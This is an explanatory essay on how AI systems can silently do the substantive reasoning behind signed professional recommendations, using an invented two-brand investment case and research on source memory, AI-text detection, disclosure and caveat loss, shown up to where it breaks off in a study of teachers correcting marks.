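# Plausible but wrong AI analysis in professional work: noticing that the AI did the reasoning, and catching the error

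## What it means for an AI to have done the reasoning

Companies and public bodies base many decisions on signed recommendations, each a few pages long, that set out a question, some evidence and a conclusion. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the whole document from a one-line request and a folder of files. A professional who signs it endorses it, meaning she adopts the recommendation as her own judgment, and her colleagues act on it as hers.

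Some of these recommendations read well and are coherent, in that their parts fit together and support the conclusion, but the conclusion is false. The person who signs could protect herself by noticing that the AI did the reasoning she thinks she did, or by seeing that the analysis is unsound, whoever produced it. These two abilities are easy to confuse, and an invented case helps to distinguish them.

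### North and South

A consumer-goods company owns two brands and has money to invest in one of them. Last year Brand North's sales grew from $50m to $60m, and Brand South's grew from $100m to $105m. An analyst gives an AI system the sales table and a folder of interview notes and asks which brand should get the money. The AI recommends North, whose sales grew 20%, compared with 5% for South. The analyst recalculates both percentages, finds that they are correct, improves the wording and signs the recommendation.

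In one of the interviews, North's sales manager had mentioned that $9m of the year's sales came from a single order that would not recur. Without that order, North's sales grew from $50m to $51m, or 2%. The memo's figures are all correct, but its advice is wrong because South is the better choice by the AI's own criterion, growth.

Who did the reasoning? The question has no single answer, because a recommendation contains several pieces of work.

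| Step | What happened in the North memo | Whose work |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | "Where should we invest?" became "which brand grew faster?" | AI |
| Choice of evidence | Sales table in, interview notes out | AI |
| Choice of method | One year's percentage growth in reported sales | AI |
| Inference | 20% is more than 5%, so North is the stronger brand | AI; the analyst rechecked the sums |
| Weighing | Growth counted for everything, brand size and the durability of the growth for nothing | AI |
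| Wording | AI draft with the analyst's edits | Both |

Everything above the last row determines what the memo recommends, and we can call it "substantive reasoning", which excludes wording. The analyst worked on the wording and on the arithmetic inside the inference. Her check was real and competent, but it could not have found the mistake, which came from the choice of evidence, where she had no part.

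*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) makes a distinction that fits her position, between carrying out an operation and governing the work. Whoever governs sets the goal and the criteria, decides when to stop, and makes the final judgment. A person can leave retrieval, drafting and calculation to an AI and still govern. The reverse also happens, when someone performs many operations personally but uses a framing and criteria that the AI supplied. The paper is theoretical and has no data, so it cannot show how common either pattern is. It does explain why the number of prompts or hours is a poor guide to who governs. In Ru's example, two people each call on an AI ten times, one to polish language and the other to generate a core argument.

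Framing is probably the step where an AI's contribution is hardest to see. Berry (2025), in *AI Sprints*, imagines a researcher who has a language model sort interviews about precarious work into themes. The model returns sensible ones such as "job insecurity", "financial stress" and "work-life balance". A researcher who accepts them may also adopt the outlook of the management consultancy documents and self-help books that the model learned from, and questions about power and capitalism then drop out of the study without anyone deciding to exclude them. Berry is reflecting on his own experiments in building software with an AI, where bad code failed visibly, which a bad analysis may not do. The influence may start even earlier. According to *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, AI particularly reshapes how people frame a problem before they consult it. If so,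 an analyst might type "which brand grew faster?" herself after a year of this influence, and the first row of the table would become hard to fill in.

### Displacement and its neighbours

Displacement occurs when an AI does the substantive reasoning that readers, and often the professional herself, assume she did. A memo headed "AI output, nobody has reviewed this" doesn't qualify, however much of it the AI produced, because readers won't assume a person did the reasoning. Displacement can be partial, since the AI can do one step and leave the next to the professional. Displacement detection is noticing that displacement has happened, in one's own work or someone else's. Authorship discrimination is telling which parts of the reasoning came from the person and which from the AI. These are descriptive labels, not established terms.

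*GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), an opinion essay in EDUCAUSE Review by Marvin Starominski-Uehara, who teaches at Temple University Japan, uses "displacement" for a gradual decline he describes in his students. They start by substantially editing what the AI drafts, later accept its arguments with only cosmetic changes, and finally cannot tell their own thoughts from what the AI generated. The essay offers no measurements. The analyst's edits to the North memo look like the middle stage, but displacement in the sense used above doesn't require a decline over time. It can happen once, in one document, to someone whose abilities are intact.

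Cognitive offloading is broader and more innocent than letting an AI do the reasoning. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to change what a task requires of the mind and so reduce the effort, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or programming a phone with a reminder. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the term to reasoning, where it means handing over a narrow, well-defined task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, while the person still decides how to structure the problem. The paper contrasts this with "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with little reasoning of one's own. If the analyst had read the interviews, decided to strip out one-off sales and asked the AI to compute the two growth rates, she would have offloaded the calculation and kept the reasoning. She may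 not see the difference at the time, however, because workers may not notice that they are offloading at all, as *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out.

Automation bias is the tendency to make mistakes by following a machine's cue despite other evidence, or by no longer looking for other evidence because the machine has given no warning. A pilot shows this bias if he shuts down an engine because a fire light came on, even though every gauge reads normal. This is not displacement, because nobody supposed that the pilot had worked out the fire warning himself. Displacement concerns where the reasoning came from, whether or not it led to a mistake. The North case may well include automation bias, since the interview notes lay unopened in the folder, but displacement would have occurred even if the folder had been empty and the AI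 had been right.

Losing a skill takes longer than a single task. Ru reserves claims about changes in ability for periods of months or more, and treats what happens within a task separately. Offloading work to an AI does not have to cause a loss of skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) borrows a distinction from education research between offloading that helps and offloading the work through which a task is meant to build skill. That distinction suits a student's exercise, which is meant to train her, but a business recommendation is meant to get a decision right. An analyst therefore most needs to keep doing the work her readers rely on her for, even if she learns nothing from it.

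### Two tests

Two proposed questions seem to help establish whether displacement has happened, but nobody has validated them as measures.

The substitution test is to ask whether the analyst would have signed the opposite advice had it been equally polished. Suppose the AI had recommended South, arguing that it is the larger brand, so each further percentage point of growth adds $1.05m there and only $0.6m at North. The analyst would have recalculated those figures, found them right, improved the wording and signed. Nothing in her procedure favoured one brand over the other, so she added nothing to the choice between them.

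She may not be a good judge of what she would have done. A company could actually run the test by having the AI write a memo for each brand from the same files and giving each analyst one of the two at random. If analysts signed 90% of the North memos and 90% of the South memos, their recommendations would depend mostly on which memo they received. The test can be wrong in both directions. An analyst with an old grudge against South would refuse the South memo without reasoning about either brand. And when the two options are close, a careful analyst could do the reasoning and still sign either memo.

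To pass the reconstruction test, the analyst must derive the result from the raw data with the memo closed, and say what would reverse it. She needs to start from the whole folder, because the sales table that the AI selected would lead her to 20% and 5% again and reassure her. With the whole folder, she would have to decide how to treat the $9m order. If *x* million dollars of North's sales are one-off, North's repeatable growth is (10 − *x*)/50, which equals South's 5% when *x* is 7.5. South is therefore ahead if North's one-off sales exceed $7.5m. Someone who has done the reasoning can produce that threshold or something like it. The analyst who signed the memo could probably say only that faster growth at South would change the answer, which is true but can be read off the memo.

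Passing the reconstruction test shows that an analyst has the reasons now, but not where she got them. She can study an AI's argument as a student studies a proof, until she could have written it herself. By then she has done the reasoning too, even though the AI did it first, and it seems pedantic to say that the AI displaced her. The test can also unfairly fail experienced people. Some buyers and lenders judge well but explain their judgments badly, and this was true long before language models.

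### Cases where the answer is less clear

Suppose the AI offers the analyst three plans: everything to North, a 70/30 split in North's favour, or North now and South next year. She picks the split because the company dislikes large bets. The weighing is partly hers, and she might pass the substitution test on the split, since she would have rejected a memo that recommended putting everything into one brand. But all three plans rest on the mistaken 20% figure, and reconstruction would reveal that every option she chose from contained the error.

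This arrangement may be common. *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) records separately who proposed and who selected each option while its team built an AI model with the help of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. In 567 reported decisions about methods or parameters, the AI made 64.6% of the proposals, while humans made 85.5% of the final choices and the AI made 9.2%. Humans selected an option the AI had proposed in 55.4% of these decisions, or about two thirds of the choices that humans made. For goals, the AI proposed only 16.9% of the options, and humans made 93.4% of the final decisions. In terms of the six steps, people on this project largely kept the framing and let the AI supply the methods.

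Guo and colleagues take the figures as a sign that decisions still rested on human judgment. That may be so, but their records show who made each choice, not why. A researcher who weighs four methods against her own criteria leaves the same entry as one who clicks on the recommended option. What happened to the AI's work afterward is consistent with either kind of choice. Of the 627 main AI outputs whose outcome participants reported, they discarded 1.0% and used 95.9% in the finished work in some form. More than half of the 627 were substantially revised first, so people were clearly reading them, but in most of those cases the AI made the revisions after a human comment. Guo and colleagues themselves worry that humans could end up as reviewers "who can only say 'yes'".

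The study is also small, and its 56 participants were reporting on their own project, partly from memory. People have reasons to remember themselves as the ones who decided. The team that wrote the paper also built the model it launches. Its press release, issued under the name ATRIA (2026), advertises the model as leaving scientific judgment with the researcher, which is also what the study found. About two thirds of the team are university students, and none of them was writing business recommendations. The percentages show that proposing and selecting can be separated on a large scale in one laboratory, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a finance department.

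Sometimes the human has the idea and the AI argues for it. Suppose the analyst has felt for months that South is the sounder brand, and she asks the AI to make the case for it. She passes the substitution test, because she would refuse to sign for North, but she may fail reconstruction completely. The results differ because she reached the conclusion herself but the AI built the argument. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes taking a belief from an AI from merely having it draft a reply, and by that distinction the analyst looks safe, since she already held the belief. But her readers think the evidence led her to South, when the evidence, the method and the inference all came afterwards, from a system that would have argued for North if she had leaned that way. Displacement has occurred at those steps, even though her hunch was right.

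In the remaining case, the analyst reaches the same view independently. On Monday she works through the folder and settles on South. On Tuesday the AI also recommends South, in better prose, which she uses. She has offloaded only the wording. This is hard to prove, because an analyst who read the AI's memo first and agreed with it may sincerely report that she had thought so all along, and memory for who contributed what gets worse within a week. Ru raises a similar problem about AI crowding out a person's own ideas, and asks for evidence from before the AI was involved, such as notes, sketches or a written hypothesis. Even with that evidence, showing that the AI crowded out an idea would take a comparison group, because people also abandon half-formed ideas when no AI is involved. For the analyst, a page dated Monday that says "South, unless the $9m order repeats" would be enough.

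### Managers have always signed other people's reasoning

Someone with experience of large organisations may find this concern overdone, since directors sign memos that analysts wrote, ministers sign what officials drafted, and nobody calls this displacement. That objection is largely right about delegation. Readers know that a director's signature doesn't mean she did the calculations, so delegation doesn't meet the second half of the definition, which requires a false impression about who did the reasoning.

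In the North case, the AI displaces the analyst, whose reasoning the director was relying on. When a director signs a human analyst's memo and a board member asks whether any of North's growth was a one-off, the analyst has either read the interviews or can admit that she hasn't. When an AI has done the reasoning instead, the director believes there is still such a person, but there isn't. She can ask the AI, and it may well find the order. But she has to think of asking, and she had an analyst so that she wouldn't need to think of everything herself.

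A harder version of the objection is that the analyst is turning into a manager. Ru cites a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which knowledge workers reported that their effort was moving from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. If everyone comes to understand an analyst's signature as "I supervised the AI that did this", the false impression disappears, and so does displacement as defined. That would be more honest, but the memo would still be missing the $9m order, and the company would still have to decide who reads the interviews. The problem is not wholly new. A consultant who presented a junior colleague's work as her own, and could not answer questions about it, was in the analyst's position without any AI. But an analyst can now get into that position alone, in a few minutes, and without intending to mislead anyone.

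### Authorship and correctness

None of this makes human reasoning right or AI reasoning wrong. The two brands give four combinations.

| | Right result: South | Wrong result: North |
|---|---|---|
| **The analyst did the reasoning** | She reads the interviews, removes the $9m order and picks South | She works out both growth rates by hand, never opens the interviews and picks North |
| **The AI did the reasoning** | The AI removes the order and recommends South; she checks the sums, edits and signs | The AI uses reported sales and recommends North; she checks the sums, edits and signs |

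The analyst behaves identically in both cells of the bottom row, so whether the company gets good advice depends entirely on the AI. The advice is equally bad in both cells of the right-hand column, but a perfect detector of AI authorship would not flag the version made without AI.

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, draw the same distinction for fact-checking. They write that authorship "is a distinct property from output correctness", and they draw on the philosopher Elgin's view that a system which gives someone a verified conclusion has replaced her judgment, however accurate the conclusion is. In their experiment with 961 people, some participants judged whether claims were true with an AI system that guided them through the evidence, and others used one that delivered a verdict. Both systems immediately raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over a group that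 had only read unrelated news. Ten days later, judging new claims without AI, the people who had used either system did no better than the news readers. A group that had searched for evidence unaided kept a large advantage, but the researchers added that group in a later phase and did not randomise it alongside the others, so that comparison is weaker. At least for short factual claims, the AI's help evidently made people more accurate without teaching them to judge claims on their own.

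If the AI reasons better than the analyst, letting its reasoning replace hers could even improve the average recommendation. But the director would still take the analyst's signature as a second opinion, when the memo contains only the AI's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gets 10 memos in 100 wrong and that an analyst who does her own reasoning catches half of those. Five bad memos then reach the director. If the AI's reasoning has replaced the analyst's, all ten reach the director, who still expects five because the memos carry the same signature as before.

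An analyst who realises that the AI did the reasoning learns that nobody checked the choice of evidence. She still has to read the interviews to find out which brand to back.

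## Whether people can tell their own reasoning from the AI's

To notice that an AI did her reasoning, an analyst has to know where each part of it came from. People mostly infer this, in a process psychologists call source monitoring. According to Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), people judge where a thought came from by the qualities of the memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones as perceptual detail, the time and place, the feelings that went with the thought, and traces of the mental work that produced it. The analyst will take a conclusion for her own if she remembers struggling towards it, and will credit a colleague if she remembers the colleague's voice. When these qualities are too faint to identify the source, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar the thought seems or how easily it comes to mind.

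People usually recognise material they produced better than material they only read. But producing some of the material can make it harder to tell who produced which part, if the parts look alike. Zindulka and colleagues cite an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences provided by the experimenter, and later misattributed large proportions of the material. An AI memo that answers an analyst's own question in the vocabulary of her own files may resemble her work more closely than almost any other source would.

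### What editing leaves in memory

Each thing the analyst did with the North memo left a memory that could later mislead her.

1. She typed the question. She will remember setting the task, which she did.
2. She read the memo, which was fluent and easy to follow. People tend to mistake ease of this kind for a sign that they produced the thought themselves.
3. She recalculated the growth rates. This took effort, and she will remember the effort. "I worked out that North is growing faster" is true of the division but not of the decision to compare growth rates.
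4. She rewrote some sentences. The memo now sounds like her, so she has lost a useful clue. When Zindulka and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether AI was involved in a piece of text, 58.2% mentioned writing style.
5. She signed the memo and defended it in a meeting. Now she also remembers making the argument aloud.

When the AI made the mistake of ignoring the interview notes, nothing happened on her screen, so she has no memory that would show that the AI chose the evidence. This sequence applies the theory to an invented case, not an experiment, but *The AI Memory Gap* includes a condition that resembles the fourth step.

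### A week later

Zindulka and colleagues recruited 184 adults in the US and the UK, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each problem. Participants then wrote a sentence expanding on each of their 40 ideas. A chatbot was available for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, which gave four combinations of human and AI work. When the chatbot was available, participants had to paste in its text and could only delete from it, so "with AI" means the AI supplied the words and the person chose among them.

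About six days later the participants came back. Few had guessed that the study was about memory. They saw their 40 sentences, mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said whether they remembered working on each one. For each sentence they remembered, they also said whether they had produced the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how confident they were in each answer.

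Participants rarely forgot having worked on something, although recognition fell from 97.6% when they had done everything themselves to 87.9% when AI had helped with both stages. They had much more trouble remembering whether an idea came from them or from the AI. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Who supplied the idea | Who supplied the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
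|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The paper reports most of these differences as odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), which can sound larger or smaller than they are. When the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, the odds of being right about the idea were 95% lower than when the participant did both. Participants who did both were right 92.4% of the time, which is odds of 92.4 to 7.6, or about 12.2 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves 0.61 to 1, which means the share of correct answers fell from about 92% to 38% (0.61/1.61).

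Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right 50% of the time. Participants did worse, claiming the AI's idea as their own about 62% of the time. An analyst who puts an AI's argument into her own words is in a similar position.

To explain why mixed work caused the most trouble, Zindulka and colleagues suggest that ideas leave little perceptual detail in memory, and that developing an idea in a sentence may make it feel self-generated. A simpler explanation is also possible, because participants in the second session saw the sentences but not the original ideas. Someone who remembered writing a sentence may have assumed that the idea was hers too, and someone who recognised a chatbot's prose may have credited the chatbot with the idea. Those assumptions are right only when the idea and the sentence came from the same source, which roughly matches the pattern in the table.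 If people relied on them, the 79.3% for all-AI work overstates how well they remembered.

A second model in the paper, which separates remembering from guessing, gives a similar result. It estimates that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they guessed, they attributed ideas to themselves 57% of the time and sentences to the AI 60% of the time. The model fits the data imperfectly, and seeing the sentences again must have helped. Still, poor memory for the source of ideas, combined with a tendency to claim them, is a problem for anyone signing a recommendation, because the ideas matter much more than the wording.

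Participants' confidence was little help in spotting their mistakes. When the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, average confidence about the idea's source was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when the participant had done both. In the first case, more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly, and their estimates exceeded their actual scores by 12% for ideas (a person with 40 correct answers would have guessed about 45) and 6% for sentences. The exact size of this overconfidence is uncertain, because the scores also counted how well people rejected sentences they had never seen, which the question didn't clearly ask them to include. For ideas, participants' estimates of their accuracy were almost unrelated to their actual accuracy.

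Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory only once, after a week, so they can't separate what people forgot during the week from what they never registered. This matters for the analyst because she probably signs the memo the day she gets it. She certainly knows then that an AI drafted it, but she may not know which of the choices behind it were hers. The study's three-word ideas about ocean plastic are only a rough stand-in for those choices. The results apply more directly to the board meeting a week later, when someone asks whose idea it was to compare growth rates. Unlike the participants, she could check the chat history, but she would first have to doubt her memory.

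### Who set the goals

It is harder to measure who did the thinking in a chat history than to see who typed what. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* says that AI models supplied 11–26% of "goal-shaping" contributions in real conversations, and takes this as evidence that users overestimate their own part. The figure comes from *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* by Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), whose results support a narrower claim.

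Kim and colleagues analysed 638 public conversations in which people used chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing or planning. They used a language model to split each message into small actions and label each action as shaping the goal, executing it, or neither. The model also extracted "requirements", which are conditions the result must meet that a reader can check with a yes or no, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. It then scored how strongly each action had influenced each requirement, with scores of 4 to 5 for stating or changing it directly and 1 to 3 for prompting it indirectly.

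Suppose the chatbot asks whether a user's parents tire easily, which scores 2, and the user then asks for the rest stop, which scores 5. If both actions count as shaping, the chatbot gets 2 of the 7 points for that requirement, or 29%. Kim and colleagues added up such points and found that users did 75–89% of the shaping, depending on the type of task, and that the models did 96–99% of the execution. The coding was over 90% accurate in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

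The models had a larger share in shaping detailed requirements than overall goals. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. The users' own requirements often originated with the AI too. In a sample of 30 user-stated requirements that the AI had indirectly influenced, 60% were prompted by something the AI had produced, such as a draft. A person who asks for a change to a draft has made a real contribution and will probably remember it as her own, but she might have asked for something quite different if she had started from a blank page.

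The 11–26% measures the AI's share of shaping the goal, not its share of the substantive reasoning. A model could supply 11% of the goal-shaping and still do all of the inference, because the coding instructions exclude advice, methods of implementation, internal reasoning and one-off decisions from the requirements. The North analyst, for example, asked which brand should get the money, and the AI silently chose to compare one year of reported sales. This coding would give her nearly all the credit for shaping the goal, and it would probably leave out the choice that ruined the memo by treating it as execution.

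Her one-line request would have made the problem worse. When Kim and colleagues instructed a simulated user to be vague and tentative, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. AI models played both user and assistant, and real people may behave differently, but someone has to supply the details that a vague request leaves out.

Nobody asked the people in the 638 conversations how much they thought they had contributed. Kim and colleagues studied this separately, with ten students who each used a chatbot to plan a day trip for their parents. The students rated their own and the chatbot's contributions on a five-point scale, then rated them again after seeing the analysis of their conversation. On average, their rating of their own part in shaping the goals rose by 0.2 points, and their rating of the chatbot's part fell by 0.4. If anything, they had slightly underestimated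 their own part in setting goals, though *Metacognitive Scaffolds* takes the study to show the opposite.

The students did change their minds about execution, lowering their rating of their own contribution by 1.8 points. The questionnaire's example of execution was "determining where to go or not to go", which is most of the content of a travel plan, so the students seem to have overestimated how many of the choices they had made. One agreed with the final plan but remarked, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Nine of the ten said the analysis had helped them notice something new.

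However, the study is very weak evidence about professionals, because its participants were ten students planning day trips. It had no comparison group that only reread its conversations, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on the screen may have influenced the second ratings.

### How a mistaken source could hide an error

The North memo is wrong whoever the analyst thinks wrote it, but she may be less likely to catch the error if she remembers the AI's reasoning as her own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier had people give arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, and later presented some of those arguments back to them as another person's. People often rejected their own arguments when only the supposed author had changed, which suggests that they examine other people's arguments more critically than their own.

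The analyst may check the AI's argument less carefully if she comes to think of it as her own. If a stranger had told her "North grew 20%, so invest in North", she might have asked what the stranger had read. She may not ask this about a conclusion she thinks is hers, because she believes she has already checked it.

This inference could be wrong for several reasons. The 2016 experiments presented people's own arguments as someone else's, whereas displacement makes someone else's argument seem like one's own, and the effect may not be equally strong in both directions. The experiments also attributed the arguments to another person, and people may be less critical of an AI. If the analyst would have accepted the memo just as readily with the AI's name on it, mistaking it for her own makes no difference. Even if seeing the AI's name led her to reject more analyses, that might not help, because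 she could reject more sound ones as well as unsound ones.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, discuss why people give their own opinions more weight than other people's when they have nothing else to go on. One explanation is that people can call up reasons for their own opinions but not for someone else's. They may construct these reasons after forming the opinion. An AI memo supplies reasons ready-made, so once an analyst has read and edited them, the memo's conclusion might come to mind with as much support as one she had reached herself. Nobody has shown this for AI memos.

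The mistake could also spread from one memo to the analyst's view of her own skill. In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) use that name for the error of treating AI-assisted work as evidence of one's own independent competence. They argue that it arises because users can't see how the AI produced its output, the output reads like the work of a skilled person, the exchange blurs who did what, and the user does less of the thinking. The paper reports no data of its own. It draws on earlier studies of coding, hiring and education, and explicitly presents these as patterns, not as a controlled test. The authors leave to future work an experiment to test the idea by comparing how competent people think they are with how well they perform, with and without AI.

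Misjudging one's skill is a different mistake from misremembering who did a step. The analyst could remember that the AI chose growth as the criterion and still overestimate her own skill at brand strategy. She could also mistakenly remember the AI's idea as her own and remain modest about her abilities. If Kim, Yu and Yi are right, the harm from overestimating her skill would show up mainly in later memos, when she no longer thinks she needs a colleague to check her work.

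Their paper also illustrates how hard the attribution problem is. They disclose that they used language models to draft text and explore concepts, and they state that the human author did all the conceptual framing and made all the final decisions. That may well be true, and they describe a structured procedure for keeping the roles apart. But if memory were the only evidence for such a statement, *The AI Memory Gap* would give readers good reason to doubt it, even if the author were honest.

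### Feeling less ownership

People are partly aware of what the AI does for them. Yin and colleagues (2026) found that people who use AI passively report less ownership of the work. Joshi and Vogel (2024) report a similar result in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* were also a few points less confident about sources when AI had been involved. So an analyst who signs a memo after ten minutes may well sense that it isn't quite hers.

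An analyst may feel that the reasoning isn't hers and still not tell anyone. Draxler and colleagues (2024) found what they call the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people feel little ownership of an AI's text but still don't name the AI as its author. People can be just as reluctant to mention a human authority. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes an experiment by Claidière and colleagues in which participants accepted a counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem because the experimenters told them it was correct. When they then had to convince someone else, none of them mentioned this, and they made up bad arguments instead. They may have remembered where the answer came from and wanted to look competent. Whether the analyst has forgotten the source or is leaving it out, a director who asks "Why North?" will hear reasons, and can't assume that the analyst reached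 the conclusion through them.

Ownership is also a feeling about the whole piece of work, while an AI may do only some of the steps. Suppose the analyst says the North memo is 60% hers, thinking of the question, the arithmetic and the edits. That estimate could be fair, and she could still miss that the AI chose the evidence, which is the step she needs to go back to.

She might also respond to the feeling by trying to make the memo seem more like her own. If longer prompts make people feel more ownership, as Joshi and Vogel's title indicates, writing a longer prompt could do that, and perhaps so could rewriting the conclusion again. But neither would get her to open the folder of interviews. She would do better to ask who decided that the interviews didn't matter and check the chat history, where she would find that nobody had mentioned them.

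## Whether reviewers can tell that an AI did the reasoning, and whether knowing helps

The director who receives the North memo has no chat history to check, so she can judge only from the memo itself. If it reads like a chatbot's writing, she may suspect that an AI did the thinking, but wording is a poor guide to who did the reasoning. One analyst might read the interviews, choose South, dictate his reasons to a chatbot and send whatever it wrote. Another might ask the chatbot which brand to back and retype its case for North in his own style. A perfect detector of AI wording would flag the South memo, although a person did the reasoning, and would pass the North memo.

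### Recognising AI writing

People aren't good at recognising AI-generated text by its wording either. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. They did worst with text, where only two of 24 results were clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. One was for stories in Hungarian. The other came from a small study of conversations, in which participants were right 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time if they didn't.

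Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. In one study, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read full-length manuscripts from their own field and judged correctly whether a human or an AI had written them 54% of the time. In another, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of the AI-written academic texts and 64% of the human-written ones. If readers as accurate as these lecturers received 100 memos, half of them written by AI, they would flag 28 or 29 of the AI memos and 18 of the human ones. A director who confronted the analysts whose memos were flagged would be wrong about four times in ten.

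The review's method may somewhat understate people's accuracy. Ramos calculates the margin of error from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged, so a study with few readers can hardly ever show accuracy clearly above chance. Two people who assessed applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet even their result doesn't count as clearly above 50%. By the same method, the surgeons' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 33% to 73%. Some people may well be good at identifying AI-generated text, especially in a kind of document they read all the time, but a director has no particular reason to think she is one of them.

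Ramos also notes that readers often rated AI-generated application statements and manuscripts as better than human-written ones, and argues that assessors should stop treating polish as a sign of quality. That advice applies to the director too. All of these results concern who produced the content, not whether a reader can tell from a memo who chose the evidence.

### Signed and unmarked

Many people don't say when they have used AI, so the director can't simply rely on her analysts to tell her. In *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are*, Mealha reports for Euronews on a survey of 9,684 working adults in the US, the UK, Canada, the EU and Latin America. Of those surveyed, 39% said they had handed in AI-assisted work without disclosing it, and 30% said they had taken praise for work that was largely the AI's. Most workplaces don't require disclosure, so most of these workers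 may not have broken a rule.

Use.AI, which published the survey, sells access to several language models in one subscription, and it benefits if AI use looks common and good for one's reputation. The 39% includes every worker who had ever done this, whether once or every week, so the director can't use it to estimate how likely it is that the memo on her desk is one of these. "AI-assisted" could also mean anything from corrected spelling to a complete analysis. The more worrying figure for her is the 64% who had used AI to complete work they couldn't have done alone, because they may not be able to check that work either.

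Ihor Herasymov, the chief executive of Use.AI, told Euronews that employees should have to report AI use only where it "materially shaped the substance of the work". This seems a sensible threshold, and it is close to asking who did the substantive reasoning. But it depends on employees knowing who did, and people who had put an AI's idea into their own words usually claimed the idea as theirs a week later. An analyst who made this mistake would omit the AI's role without meaning to mislead anyone.

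When nobody mentions the AI, the director takes the memo as a person's work because it has an analyst's name on it.

### How caveats disappear on the way up

Ordinary editing may change the memo again before anyone commits money. Suppose the AI's draft recommended North "if last year's orders repeat". The analyst cuts that condition because it sounds like hedging. The director, who has one slide for the subject, writes "North is our growth brand", and the board approves the investment.

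*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of the assumptions, uncertainties and objections on which a recommendation depends as it passes from one document to the next. In Hill's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. A later document reports that analysis has identified Option A as optimal. As a result, the person authorising the commitment can no longer see, understand and challenge all the grounds needed to justify it.

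In Hill's account, a document's length doesn't determine whether readers see the condition that matters. People were dropping caveats from briefings long before language models, but Hill suggests that AI can make the problem worse by producing more intermediate documents, faster, each of which looks complete.

This is a theory, and Hill has no data on how often caveats disappear or how much harm this does. It makes a testable prediction that decisions with a larger gap should be riskier even when the underlying analyses are equally good and the contributors relied on AI equally sensibly. If they weren't, the theory would add little to the familiar observation that bad analysis leads to bad decisions.

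Hill also points out that an executive can know which AI model contributed without knowing which assumption changed the ranking of the options. The label "AI-assisted" is short enough to be kept when an analysis is passed up to the board, but the condition "if last year's orders repeat" gets dropped. Disclosure would therefore have to help by making reviewers look harder, and several experiments bear on whether it does.

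### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh (four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8) or too lenient (one was correct, so it deserved 2). The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system, and then asked what mark the work deserved.

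The table gives the average distance between the teachers' own marks and the fair one.

| Proposed mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Teachers on average removed only about half of the harsh error and less than half of the lenient one, whoever was said to have given the mark, although the list in front of them made the fair mark easy to work out. When the mark was harsh, teachers corrected somewhat less of the error if the mark was labelled as coming from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the label widened the gap between the teachers' marks and the fair mark by 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, including their subject and where they worked.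 The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%.

When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, and on its own it doesn't rule out the label doing as much harm as it did when the mark was too harsh. But a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

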